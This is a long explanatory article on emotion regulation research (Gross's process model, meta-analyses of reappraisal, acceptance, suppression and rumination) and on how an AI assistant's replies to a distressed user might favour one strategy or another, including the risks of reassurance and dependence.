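# Which emotion regulation strategies should an AI assistant support in its users

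## What emotion regulation is, and what an assistant can do about it

Emotion regulation is anything a person does to influence which emotions they have, when and how strongly they have them, and how they show them. Examples include leaving a party before an ex arrives, phoning a sister, and deciding that a rude email was probably just hurried. Much of the research uses terms that James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University, set out in the 1990s. *Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work* quotes his definition, under which these processes "may be automatic or controlled, conscious or unconscious", so a person can regulate an emotion without deciding to. Regulation can also strengthen or prolong an emotion, as when someone works up their anger before a confrontation or tries to make a good mood last.

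People now talk about their feelings with AI assistants, meaning general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Any reply an assistant gives an upset person favours some way of handling the feeling. Even asking "do you want to tell me more?" keeps the person on the subject.

Suppose a user writes to an assistant at half past midnight that their manager has given the project they built to a colleague. They feel humiliated and cannot stop going over it. The message contains no request, so the assistant has to choose what kind of help to give.

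### The process model

Gross's process model breaks an emotion into four steps. A person meets a situation, attends to some part of it, interprets what it means for them (psychologists say "appraises"), and responds with feelings, bodily changes and behaviour. For the user, the situation is the manager's decision. They might attend to the colleague's name in the announcement, and might interpret the decision as "everyone now knows I wasn't good enough". They respond with humiliation, a hot face, and a message to a chatbot in the middle of the night.

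The response often changes the situation, and then the steps begin again. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes a similar case in which a boss criticises an employee. The employee notices the boss's angry eyes, thinks "I am going to get fired", flushes and apologises. The boss then softens and praises the rest of the employee's work, and the steps begin again, this time more pleasantly. A situation can also be internal. A thought such as "I am a loser" can start the sequence when the person is alone, which is roughly the user's situation at half past midnight.

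Gross identified five points at which people can regulate an emotion. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* illustrates them with a horror film. A viewer can choose a comedy instead (situation selection), turn on the lights or mute the sound in a frightening scene (situation modification), close their eyes (attentional deployment), remind themselves it is only a film (cognitive change), or take deep breaths once they are afraid (response modulation).

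Kobylińska, Lewczuk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies measured by self-report and EMG* that Gross called everything up to and including cognitive change "antecedent-focused" because it can take effect before the emotional response is fully under way. He called response modulation, which comes later, "response-focused". Brain recordings give this order some support. *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions* cites work on the late positive potential, an electrical signal that grows when people look at something emotional. Distraction began to shrink the signal about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, and reappraisal after about 1,500. The order shouldn't be taken too strictly, according to the same article, because several processes can run at once and people switch between them.

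### Where each strategy fits

Reappraisal, the standard example of cognitive change, means reinterpreting an event to change how one feels about it. Distraction, a form of attentional deployment, means turning attention away from what provokes the feeling. Suppression, a form of response modulation, means holding back the outward expression of a feeling. In everyday speech, "suppressing" a feeling often means pushing away the feeling itself, which may have different effects.

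Laboratory versions of these strategies are narrow. Kobylińska and colleagues showed women a series of unpleasant photographs for seven seconds each and gave them instructions before each block. For reappraisal, the women were told to interpret the scene so that it had a neutral meaning and stirred as little emotion as possible. For distraction, they thought about something else, and for suppression, they kept a neutral face. In a control condition, they just looked. Such clear instructions make the strategies easy to compare, but the women didn't have to keep dealing with what upset them, as someone in conflict with a coworker does.

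Problem solving means doing something about the event that caused the feeling. In the model, this is situation modification. If the user asks the manager to reconsider and gets part of the project back, there is less to feel humiliated about. Problem solving also includes planning what to say, and the planning itself may calm or frighten a person before anything changes.

Rumination is going over a distressing matter repeatedly without moving towards a resolution. It fits best under attentional deployment, because it keeps attention on the matter while distraction moves it away, although each repetition also reinterprets the event, usually for the worse. People seldom ruminate in order to feel better, but Gross's definition covers automatic and unconscious processes, so rumination still belongs in the model. It can feel like problem solving because both involve thinking hard about the same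 facts, but problem solving leads to a next step. The user's phrase "cannot stop going over it" suggests that their thinking has not.

Acceptance doesn't fit neatly into Gross's model. It means letting a feeling be present without judging it or trying to change it, whereas each of the model's five points is a place to change something. Someone who accepts a feeling is not trying to modulate it, so acceptance is not clearly a form of response modulation, even though both happen after the feeling has begun.

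Acceptance probably fits better under cognitive change, because the sequence can repeat and a feeling can itself be the situation. The user notices the humiliation, thinks "only a weak person would be this upset over a project", and is now ashamed as well as humiliated. Acceptance acts on that second interpretation. The user may still believe that the manager slighted them, but they stop treating their own reaction as more bad news. Acceptance can succeed and leave the original feeling about as strong as before, so a study that measures only how bad people feel may miss its effect.

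### Six replies to the same message

An assistant could answer the user in any of the following ways, each representing a role it might regularly take.

| Role | Sample reply | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reframer | "Projects often change hands because of workload or timing. The decision may have had little to do with how good your work was. What other explanations can you think of?" | Cognitive change, aimed at the event |
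| Acceptance guide | "Humiliation hurts, and you don't have to argue yourself out of it tonight. Try noticing where you feel it, and let it be there for a few minutes without deciding what it means about you." | Cognitive change, aimed at the feeling |
| Concealment adviser | "Don't let anyone see this tomorrow. Keep your face neutral, congratulate your colleague and get on with your day." | Response modulation |
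| Planner | "Let's work out what to say to your manager. You could ask for twenty minutes, find out how the decision came about, and say what part you still want in the project. Shall we draft your first two sentences?" | Situation modification |
| Soother | "I'm so sorry. Anyone would feel humiliated by that, and you did nothing wrong. Come back whenever it gets bad, at any hour, and I'll help you feel better." | Response modulation, with the comfort coming from the assistant |
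| Connector | "Do you have a friend who knows you and knows this job? You could text them now and ask to talk tomorrow. I can help you word it." | Situation modification, by bringing in another person |

The model describes emotion regulation within one person, whereas an assistant tries to influence that process from outside. There is a separate theory of how people help each other regulate emotions, but the model's five points still show which part of the process each reply is meant to change.

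When the soother says "Anyone would feel humiliated by that", it is validating the user's feeling, which means treating it as understandable. "You did nothing wrong" is endorsement, because it agrees with the user's account when the assistant has heard only one side. An assistant can validate without endorsing, and any of the other roles could also open with a sentence of validation. The rest of the soother's reply is reassurance, which is comfort meant to remove worry or doubt without helping the user handle the next occasion. The only help it offers for that occasion is that the user can come back to the assistant.

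In most of these roles, an assistant can either help the user do the work or do it for them. The reframer's reply ends with a question, so the user has to come up with their own interpretation. Another reframer might supply a finished interpretation, and the user would need to return for the next one. Likewise, a planner can draft two sentences with the user or write the whole speech. Psychologists and teachers use the word scaffolding for temporary help designed so that the person can later manage without it. Whether the assistant provides scaffolding or does the job for the user may affect later reliance as much as the choice of role does.

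The table has no reply that distracts the user, though an assistant could easily suggest a film or a quiz. It also has no reply meant to encourage rumination, but an assistant could do that by accident if it asked the user to retell the story in more detail every time they came back to it.

### How many people use AI this way

Survey figures run from under 3% to nearly 30%, in large part because pollsters put different questions to different groups.

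The most straightforward national figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, including people who don't use chatbots. In the survey, 10% said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), and 4% said in response to a separate question that they use them for companionship. About half of US adults don't use chatbots at all, so around one in five chatbot users turn to them for emotional support. The share is also one in five among all adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

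Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey, reports a much higher figure: 27% of US adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. In the survey's tables, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 66% of the group had used AI for entertainment and 32% for discussing their feelings. That 32% is about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's result. The answer also depends on the wording, since half of the same 1,000 people agreed with the statement that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings".

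Surveys that leave out non-users find higher rates. In Israel, 29.3% of 584 AI users had turned to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping, as Blizovsky (2026) reported in Hebrew on the science site Hayadan. Among respondents with severe distress, the share was 47%. Gawel (2026) covered the same study in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, a title that rounds the 29.3% up. At the low end, Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. That label sounds clinical, and a teenager who complains to a chatbot about a friend might not think it applies.

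For US adults, Pew's one in ten is the safest single figure. It is the share who ever do this, and it doesn't measure how often they do it or whether they could stop.

### Use, reliance and dependence

If the user writes to the assistant at midnight, sleeps, and talks to the manager on Thursday, that is ordinary use. Writing again a month later about something else is also ordinary use if the rest of the user's life carries on as before.

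A reliance intention is what a person says, shortly after using an assistant, about wanting or needing it next time. Researchers can measure this with one question at the end of a conversation. A high score may reflect a sensible judgement, as when people plan to return to a good physiotherapist. It could equally be an early sign of trouble, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

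Emotional dependence is a lasting pattern of needing the assistant, with distress when it is unavailable or harm to the rest of the user's life. By spring, for example, the user might be unable to sleep after a bad day without a conversation, panic when the service is down, and have stopped calling the friend they used to talk to about work. No question asked on the first night could have detected this dependence, because it took months to develop. Counting messages would not be enough either, since a person can write to an assistant every day and not mind when it is unavailable.

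Many survey questions fall between these categories. Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Expecting to miss something is closer to a reliance intention than to dependence. The answers do not show that these users would actually be distressed, or that anything else in their lives has suffered.

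### Why feeling better is weak evidence of coping better

In the same survey, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. They may well feel better afterward, but people tend to write when they feel worst, and most bad moods lift somewhat on their own. Some of these users would have felt better an hour later without talking to anyone. A comparison group can help separate the effect of talking to AI from this natural recovery.

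A comparison group does not help if the study stops too early. The soother's reply might ease the humiliation faster than the planner's, because the planner's makes the user picture an uncomfortable meeting. But a week later, the planner's user may know why the manager made the decision, while the soother's user is in the same position at work and has learned that opening the app brings relief. Relief reinforces whatever the person did just before it. Someone who gets comfort every time may never find out that the feeling would have passed, or that they could have handled it themselves.

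A user who was coping better would recover sooner the next time a project went to somebody else, deal with the manager more sensibly, and need less help to do it. A mood rating at the end of one conversation cannot measure that. Relief still has value. At half past midnight, with work in the morning, sleep may help the user most, and they will probably plan a better conversation with the manager once they have slept.

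## Experiments and questionnaires on reappraisal, acceptance and suppression

Most research on emotion regulation uses experiments or questionnaires to study how people handle their feelings alone. In experiments like the one with unpleasant photographs, psychologists tell people which strategy to use and compare the results. In questionnaire studies, they ask people which strategies they usually use and how they have been feeling, and check which answers are correlated.

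Reappraisal usually does best in experiments, but in questionnaires its link with good mental health is fairly weak. Both results matter for an assistant, because a single reply works much like an experimenter's instruction, while a year of similar replies could form a habit in the user.

### What happens when people follow instructions

Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012), in *Dealing with feeling*, combined 306 experimental comparisons. They sorted the instructions given to participants by the points in Gross's process model and calculated how far each type moved people's emotions in the intended direction. Their measure, d, is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cognitive change, which includes reappraisal, had an average effect of 0.36. Response modulation, which includes suppression, averaged 0.16, and attentional deployment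 had no average effect (0.00).

That zero is misleading. Distraction helped people and concentration set them back by almost the same amount, so the two cancelled out. The subtypes are more informative than the averages:

| Instruction | Point in the process model | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Take another perspective on the event | Cognitive change | 0.45 |
| Reinterpret the event | Cognitive change | 0.36 |
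| Hide the expression of the emotion | Response modulation | 0.32 |
| Distract yourself | Attentional deployment | 0.27 |
| Reinterpret your own emotional response | Cognitive change | 0.23 |
| Suppress the feeling itself | Response modulation | −0.04 |
| Suppress thoughts of the event | Response modulation | −0.12 |
| Concentrate on the emotion or its cause | Attentional deployment | −0.26 |

The user who lost their project might reinterpret the event by remembering that the manager is short of staff this month, or take another perspective by considering how the announcement looked to someone in a different department, who probably skimmed it and forgot it. With an effect of 0.45, the average person who follows the instruction does better than about two thirds of the comparison group, though the two groups still overlap a great deal.

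The figures in this table, including the surprisingly high 0.32 for hiding one's expression, combine what people said they felt, how they behaved and how their bodies reacted. Penn State's *Which Emotion Strategies Work Best?*, part of a textbook, gives Webb and colleagues' results separately for each. Cognitive change had an effect of 0.45 on feelings and 0.55 on behaviour, with no reliable effect on physiology. Response modulation had a large effect on behaviour (0.90) and no reliable effect on feelings, and it made bodily reactions slightly stronger when the aim was to calm them (−0.19). So the effect for hiding expression is probably 0.32 largely because people who try to keep a straight face usually can. A user who followed the concealment adviser's suggestion would look calmer at work but feel about as humiliated as before.

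Acceptance has no row of its own because, as Penn State's *Cognitive Change* explains, Webb and colleagues counted it under reinterpreting one's own emotional response, where it seemed to fit best in Gross's model. The 0.23 for that category is therefore the closest score for acceptance, though it is slightly unfair because it measures only how much the emotion changed.

Distraction worked about equally well whether people thought about something pleasant or something neutral. A neutral subject might therefore be enough when an assistant is trying to distract someone.

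In an experiment described in the same textbook, Thomas Denson and colleagues (2012) had people recall an occasion in the past year when someone made them angry, then write for 20 minutes. The rumination group wrote about the causes and consequences of the event and why people had acted as they did. The reappraisal group wrote about lessons they had learned and other positive aspects of the event. A third group described the layout of their university campus, and a fourth wrote whatever came to mind. Anger fell in every group except the rumination group.

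The rumination instructions sound sensible. A sympathetic friend or a chatbot might also ask "Why do you think they did that?" or "What does it mean to you?" The fourth group got no instructions on how to handle their anger, and they calmed down anyway. This makes leaving people alone a stronger alternative to reappraisal than it might seem, at least for anger about something that is already over.

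Ratings of feeling can be biased in these experiments, because someone who has just spent two minutes trying to see a film in a better light knows what answer the experimenter is hoping for. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined 78 studies that measured bodily reactions, which are harder to fake. Reappraisal and suppression had rather small effects on heart rate, sweating and similar responses, and the results varied widely between studies. Effects on frowning and the startled blink, measured with electrodes on the face, were medium-sized and more consistent. People can frown less on purpose but have little control over the blink, so the improvement probably isn't only due to participants trying to please the experimenter.

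Critics have also questioned whether the averages from Webb and colleagues are accurate and apply outside the laboratory. Miles, Sheeran and Webb defended the averages on both points in *Meta-analytic estimates predict the effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies*. They attributed the criticism to misunderstandings about which studies the averages included and to disagreements over method.

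A bigger gap, for an assistant, is that these results cover only three of the five points in Gross's model. They leave out situation selection and situation modification, which includes problem solving. The best-known ranking of strategies therefore omits problem solving, which could get the user their project back. The omission is understandable, since people watching a film of a car crash can't do anything about the crash. The people in these experiments also mostly had to find a new interpretation themselves, and one supplied by somebody else may work differently.

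### What people say they usually do

Much of the research on habits uses the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, which James Gross and Oliver John published in 2003. It measures how much people control their emotions by changing how they think about a situation (reappraisal) and how much they keep their emotions to themselves (suppression). In Gross and John's studies, people who often reappraised reported better moods and closer relationships, and people who often suppressed reported the opposite. Gross and John found no correlation between the two habits. Later findings on this are mixed, according to *Depression and emotion regulation strategy use moderate age-related attentional positivity bias*, and in several studies, the more people reappraised, the less they suppressed.

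Aldao, Nolen-Hoeksema and Schweizer (2010), in *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology*, combined 241 effect sizes from 114 studies of how habitual use of six strategies relates to symptoms of anxiety, depression, eating disorders and substance use. Rumination had a large association with more symptoms, and avoidance and suppression had medium to large ones. People who often used problem solving, reappraisal or acceptance had fewer symptoms. This association was medium to large for problem solving and small to medium for reappraisal and acceptance.

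Aldao and colleagues called it surprising that reappraisal and acceptance were less strongly linked to symptoms than rumination was. It is surprising, because reappraisal is central to cognitive behavioural therapy, the most widely taught talking treatment, and a newer family of therapies is named after acceptance. One reading is that giving up harmful strategies matters more than adopting helpful ones. For a user who is ruminating late at night, that would make interrupting the rumination more urgent than finding the perfect reinterpretation.

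Newer studies match earlier ones on rumination but not on acceptance. *Emotion regulation strategies in depressive and anxiety symptoms in youth* (Schäfer, Naumann and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, found that acceptance had the strongest link with fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety in young people, while avoidance and rumination had the strongest links with more. Kraft, Ebner and colleagues (2023) gathered 386 effect sizes from 184 studies of children and adolescents. According to their summary for the Society of Clinical Psychology, rumination, avoidance and acceptance had the largest associations with symptoms, followed by suppression. Reappraisal and problem solving generally had the smallest, and some of those could not be distinguished from zero.

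Acceptance had therefore moved from near the bottom of the list to near the top, while problem solving had moved down. Age may explain some of this change, although Kraft and colleagues found no sign in their sample that it accounted for the weak results for reappraisal and problem solving. The pattern for acceptance also appears in adults. In *How Emotion Regulation and Illness Identity Shape Mental Health*, a study of adults born with heart disease, rumination again had the strongest correlation with more symptoms and acceptance the strongest with fewer. Aldao and colleagues also had fewer studies to analyze in 2010, so some of their estimates may have been imprecise.

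*The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts* (Ford, Lam and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed research on acceptance as a habit. In the first of its three studies, 1,003 students at the University of California, Berkeley, filled in questionnaires, and those who accepted their emotions and thoughts had better psychological health on every measure. Acceptance and reappraisal were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so mostly different people use them. Acceptance had a much stronger negative correlation with brooding (−0.58), but most of the links between acceptance and health remained when Ford and colleagues controlled for rumination.

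In the second study, 156 women gave a three-minute speech to a camera about their qualifications for a job, knowing that judges would watch the recording. The speech upset them considerably, but the women who scored higher on acceptance reported somewhat less negative emotion (a correlation of −0.20). Everyone had the same task, so the difference can't be due to the more accepting women having an easier one.

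The third study followed 222 people in the Denver area who had recently been through something stressful. They completed a questionnaire on acceptance, and about a week later they began recording each night, for two weeks, how they had felt during the worst event of the day. Six months after that, they reported on their psychological health. People who had scored higher on acceptance felt less bad during daily stresses and had better psychological health six months later. Feeling less bad during daily stresses statistically accounted for some or all of the link between acceptance and later health, depending on the measure of health.

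Ford and colleagues also asked whether people habitually accept situations. This had no correlation with accepting feelings and almost none with psychological health. The user can accept feeling humiliated without accepting that the project is gone, and better health goes with accepting the feeling. Resigning oneself to a situation that can still change may even do harm. An assistant that suggests acceptance should probably say whether it means the feeling or the situation.

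There are two reasons for caution. First, Ford and colleagues controlled for gender, ethnicity, income and stress in the third study, but they measured psychological health only at the end. Some people may have been depressed from the start, judged their feelings harshly because of it, and still been depressed six months later. Second, the questionnaire measures acceptance largely by asking how often people tell themselves they shouldn't be feeling or thinking as they do, and then reversing the score. Low scorers therefore criticise themselves a lot, which is common in depression. This overlap may partly explain why acceptance does so well in recent questionnaire studies.

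### Why the two designs disagree

An experiment tests what a strategy does when everyone in a group uses it for a few minutes. A questionnaire records how often people think they use it, whether or not it works, so the two methods can easily give different results. For example, somebody may reappraise all day because they have a difficult job, or because their earlier reinterpretations didn't convince them. They would score high on reappraisal even though they might well be miserable.

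People who often use a strategy are not necessarily good at it. *Differential effects of trait-like emotion regulation use and situational emotion regulation ability* reports on about 250 patients with mood and anxiety disorders, who described how they usually regulate their emotions and did a task that measured how well they could do so. Patients who said they reappraised more had less depression (a correlation of about −0.5). Task performance was not associated with any of their symptoms, and it was almost unrelated to how much they said they reappraised (correlations of 0.14 for threatening material and 0.08 for sad material). *The Association of Emotion Regulation and Somatic Symptoms* likewise reports no significant association between questionnaire scores and performance on a regulation task.

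An assistant could help a user reinterpret an event successfully and still learn nothing about whether the user will later do so unprompted.

Researchers also use "suppression" to mean different things. Gross (2002) means only hiding expression, but Aldao and colleagues also included attempts to hold back thoughts, which did much worse in the experiments. Thought suppression may therefore explain some of the poor results for suppression in questionnaire studies.

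The questionnaire studies can't show what causes what, which is their main limit. Rumination might make people depressed, depression might make people ruminate by giving them more to go over and less energy to do anything else, or something like poor sleep or debt might cause both. The wording of the questions also overlaps, since asking how often someone dwells on feeling bad is partly asking how often they feel bad. An effect of any size is compatible with all of these explanations.

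Studies that follow people over time give slightly better evidence. *Emotion Regulation Predicts Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* describes a meta-analysis by Cavicchioli and colleagues of studies that measured strategies first and symptoms later in children and adolescents. Habits such as rumination predicted later anxious and depressive symptoms, but adaptive strategies, the group that includes reappraisal and acceptance, didn't. That fits the idea that stopping harmful habits matters more than adding good ones. But nobody assigned these young people to ruminate, so something else about them could explain both the habit and the later symptoms.

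The same article mentions a study by Lennarz and colleagues that tracked adolescents' emotions in everyday life. Problem solving, reappraisal and acceptance all reduced their negative emotions more than rumination did. So the adaptive strategies seem to help from moment to moment, even where the habit of using them doesn't predict symptoms much later.

### Quick relief and slower recovery

Reappraisal and acceptance may also work at different speeds. A common view is that reappraisal brings immediate relief, whereas acceptance can feel worse at first but lets the feeling run its course, so that it troubles the person less next time. If so, makers who judge an assistant by how users feel at the end of a conversation could underrate acceptance.

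The first half of this view has decent support. *Comparing reappraisal and acceptance strategies to understand the neural architecture of emotion regulation* (Monachesi, Grecucci and colleagues, 2023) lists five experiments in which reappraisal reduced negative emotion slightly more than acceptance did, and two that found no significant difference. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two strategies using film clips, first in a group of 59 people and then in another of 33. Both strategies made the negative clips less upsetting, and reappraisal had the larger effect in both groups.

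However, reappraisal takes more effort than acceptance. Monachesi and colleagues found only one experiment that asked about effort, and its participants said acceptance was easier. Someone exhausted late at night might manage to accept a feeling when they can't think of a better way to interpret the situation, but none of the experiments here tested people in that state.

The second half of the view, that acceptance helps later, is harder to establish. Rompilla, Bazar and colleagues (2026), in *Action control in emotion regulation*, cite earlier experiments in which brief acceptance exercises made people feel worse while they faced something unpleasant and better when they met it again. The researchers suggest that people who reappraise have to keep checking whether the unwanted feeling is still there, which may keep the old distress in mind, much as trying not to think about a white elephant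 brings it to mind. Acceptance doesn't require this checking because the person isn't aiming for a different feeling.

Rompilla and colleagues studied how this might work years after an event, in 33 students whose parents had divorced about 11 years earlier on average. The study was exploratory, and the researchers had not registered any predictions in advance. The students watched a scene from *Kramer vs. Kramer* in which a father explains new custody arrangements to his crying son. They didn't know the study was about divorce, and the researchers asked about their parents only afterward. By chance, 11 saw the scene with instructions to reappraise, 8 with instructions to accept their feelings, and 14 with no special instructions.

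Afterward the students did a test in which they had to click on the colour of a word and ignore its meaning (the word "red" in blue letters, say). The reappraisal group responded faster than the other two, without making more mistakes, but didn't report feeling any better. Reappraisal may therefore help people get on with a task, which would be useful to somebody who has work in the morning, but this study doesn't show that it brings quick emotional relief.

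Among students who seldom reappraised, those whose parents had divorced longer ago said the film brought back fewer bad feelings. Among students with average or high reappraisal scores, time since the divorce made no significant difference. Rompilla and colleagues suggest that a habit of reappraisal might stop old distress from fading. Acceptance showed the opposite pattern, as their theory would predict, but the difference between students high and low in acceptance was not statistically significant.

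This idea is interesting, but there is very little evidence for it so far. The study compared students at different times after a divorce and didn't track anyone's distress over time. It measured distress with a single question. With only 33 people, a few unusual students could produce or hide a pattern like this, and it would be a mistake to steer an assistant away from reappraisal because of it.

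An older and larger experiment points the other way. In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, Dunn, Billotti and colleagues (2009) showed 89 healthy adults twelve and a half minutes of real footage from the aftermath of road accidents, including screaming victims and dead bodies. People told to accept their emotions felt no better or worse during the film than people given no instructions. Their sweat response rose less in the five minutes afterward, which might indicate quicker recovery, but they reported more negative feeling over the following week.

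Ford and colleagues list this experiment among those in which acceptance reduced negative emotion, but Dunn and colleagues didn't find that. It isn't a clean test of acceptance, though, because the instructions also told people to immerse themselves in the film, which showed a car wreck, and immersion is different from letting a feeling be present.

Ford and colleagues' six-month study is therefore the best evidence that acceptance helps over time, despite the problems already described. Beliefs about emotion may also play a part. According to *Lay Theories About Whether Emotion Helps or Hinders*, people who see emotion as generally useful are more accepting of their own reactions, less distressed by them, and report greater wellbeing over time. Present evidence better supports reappraisal for quick relief. It is reasonable to expect acceptance to work better in the long term, but nobody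 has properly tested this by assigning people to one strategy or the other for months.

### What suppression costs and what it achieves

Suppression has the worst reputation of the three. Some of this is deserved, particularly when other people are present.

Butler, Egloff and colleagues, in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (2003), asked pairs of women who had never met to discuss an upsetting topic. In the first of two experiments, one woman in each pair hid her emotions, reappraised or behaved naturally. Only suppression disrupted the conversation, and it raised the other woman's blood pressure. In the second experiment, the women who suppressed also felt worse, and both partners' blood pressure rose. These pairs had less rapport and were less inclined to become friends.

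Reappraisal didn't have these effects in the first experiment, even though it also reduced the women's emotional responses, so calmness doesn't seem to be the problem. A person who has calmed down can still react to what the other person says, but someone busy controlling their face may not react to much.

Suppression can also harm people who know each other well. *The consequences of suppressing affective displays in romantic relationships* describes an experiment in which one partner in each couple was told to either hide or show their emotions during an emotional conversation, without the other partner knowing. When one partner suppressed their emotions, both had stronger stress responses, including more of the hormone cortisol, and the couples showed less intimacy in a test that involved touch. Because the comparison group was told to express their feelings, some of the difference may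 come from the benefits of being open. These harms may also vary by culture.

The evidence that suppression strains the body is weaker when people are alone than in the conversation experiments, where they have to hide a feeling and keep up their side of a discussion. Gross and Robert Levenson concluded from early experiments that suppression "exacts a palpable physiological cost". But Zaehringer and colleagues point to studies in which people's heart rates rose, fell or stayed the same during suppression. In much of this research, people watched films or looked at pictures by themselves.

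Suppression has a more reliable effect on memory. Dunn and colleagues review experiments in which people who hid their expressions later remembered less of what they had seen, while people who reappraised remembered as much as usual. In a meeting with the manager, a user who keeps a neutral face might come out unsure what the manager said about the project.

Forgetting can also be welcome. In the experiment with the accident footage, Dunn and colleagues told one group to suppress both what they showed and what they felt. This group felt less fear during the film than the group given no instructions. A week later, they remembered less of the film, and more of them had had no unwanted memories of it during the week. Dunn and colleagues suggest that this kind of forgetting might help ambulance crews and others who regularly see terrible things.

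The lower fear seems to contradict Webb and colleagues, who found that suppressing a feeling had no effect on average. The instructions probably explain the difference. Dunn and colleagues told people to take a detached attitude and think about the film objectively, which is very close to taking another perspective, the most effective strategy in the table above. The lower fear may therefore have come from reappraisal. The volunteers were also healthy adults with no history of post-traumatic stress disorder, so the result may not extend to people who are already struggling.

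Some findings from outside the laboratory hint that holding back emotion can go with coping well. Dunn and colleagues cite research in which people who tended to avoid unpleasant emotions had relatively little distress in the five years after a bereavement, and research linking the ability to suppress expression with good adjustment after the September 11 attacks. Both findings are correlations and have the same problems as the correlations that count against suppression. The second concerns the ability to hide an emotion when necessary, which is different from hiding it all the time.

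The concealment adviser's reply therefore suits some moments better than others. If the user has to sit through a ten-minute announcement and congratulate a colleague, keeping a neutral face will get them through it, and looking composed in front of the manager may be worth some discomfort. It is unlikely to make them feel less humiliated, though. If they also hide their feelings that evening from a friend who asks how work is going, the friend is likely to find the conversation harder, and the user may lose some of the closeness that would have helped.

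## Why the best strategy depends on the situation

Keeping a neutral face can get a user through an announcement at work but later spoil an evening with a friend. Many psychologists now think every emotion regulation strategy is helpful in some situations and useless or harmful in others. Bonanno and Burton (2013) use the term "fallacy of uniform efficacy" for the assumption that a strategy is healthy or unhealthy regardless of the situation.

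The best strategy probably does depend on the situation, and there are sensible theories about which strategy suits which situation. But those theories have had mixed results in everyday life. In the largest studies that followed people through ordinary days, people who matched strategies to situations in the recommended way were no happier than the rest.

### Feelings that get something done

The best-known theory concerns how much control people have over the situation. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured how well 170 people could reappraise, how severe and how controllable their recent stress was, and how depressed they were. In the reappraisal test, participants watched film clips while trying to see the situation "in a more positive light", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in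 Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*. Better reappraisers were less depressed when their stress was uncontrollable (an ailing spouse, for instance) but more depressed when it was controllable.

Troy and colleagues' explanation is that unpleasant feelings push people to fix things. For example, a tenant who is good at not minding the damp may not get it fixed. Troy suggested in the same release that problem solving and seeking support might work better for controllable stress.

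The study can't establish this, because depression can also keep people from solving a problem that is solvable. The evidence that reappraisal does harm is weaker than the evidence that it sometimes doesn't help. The review *Psychological Resilience* cites several studies in which reappraisal was associated with better coping under uncontrollable adversity. Under controllable adversity, some studies linked it to worse coping and others found no link.

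Ford and Troy (2019) argue more broadly against relying on reappraisal, partly on the grounds that it often fails. In laboratory experiments, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried to reappraise than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of the people who tried reappraisal on the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the scale's midpoint.

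Another criticism of reappraisal is that, when it works, it can remove a feeling the person needed. People who used it to calm down during an economic game accepted more unfair offers, and people who used it to reduce fear in a risk-taking game made riskier decisions. People who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

The result on unfair offers is open to argument, because refusing an offer usually leaves both players with nothing, so the calmer players may have earned more money. The studies of real decisions in *Psychological Resilience* are more worrying. Reappraisal seemed to hinder political action during an election and health precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The students in Rompilla and colleagues' divorce study did respond faster after reappraising, but the experimenter had given them a task, whereas the user would have to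 decide to see the manager.

One finding doesn't fit the theory about control. Ford and Troy describe a study of Latinx people in the United States in which frequent reappraisal went with more depression among those who perceived a lot of racial oppression, and less among those who perceived little. One person can do little about racism, so by that theory reappraisal should have gone with less depression in the first group. Ford and Troy suggest that reappraisal may backfire when someone's identity is threatened, because talking oneself out of anger at an injustice can feel like self-betrayal. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. It might matter for the user, who is humiliated by what the decision implies about them as well as upset about the project.

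### How strong the feeling is

Another theory is that distraction suits strong feelings and reappraisal suits mild ones. To reappraise something, a person has to keep thinking about it, which is hard when it is very upsetting, whereas distraction lets them turn their attention away early.

In *Emotion-regulation choice* (2011), Sheppes, Scheibe and colleagues let people choose between reappraisal and distraction before unpleasant pictures or electric shocks. They mostly chose reappraisal when the intensity was low and distraction when it was high. The three experiments had only 16 to 20 participants each, but the pattern has held up. *Identifying the determinants of emotion regulation choice* (Matthews, Webb and colleagues, 2021) combined 51 tests of whether intensity affects the choice of strategy and found an average correlation of 0.61, which is very large for psychology.

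These experiments show which strategies people choose, but people can choose badly, and there is less evidence on which strategies work. Ford and Troy cite experiments in which reappraisal was less successful against intense stressors. They also cite a study in which the firefighters who most often tried to reappraise intense laboratory stressors were most at risk of post-traumatic symptoms after traumatic events.

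*Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared distraction with hiding one's expression. The 16 participants rated how bad they felt on a nine-point scale. After highly unpleasant pictures, their average rating was 5.5 when they just looked and 4.2 when they solved an equation printed over the picture. When they hid their expression, it was 5.0, which was not a statistically significant change from just looking.

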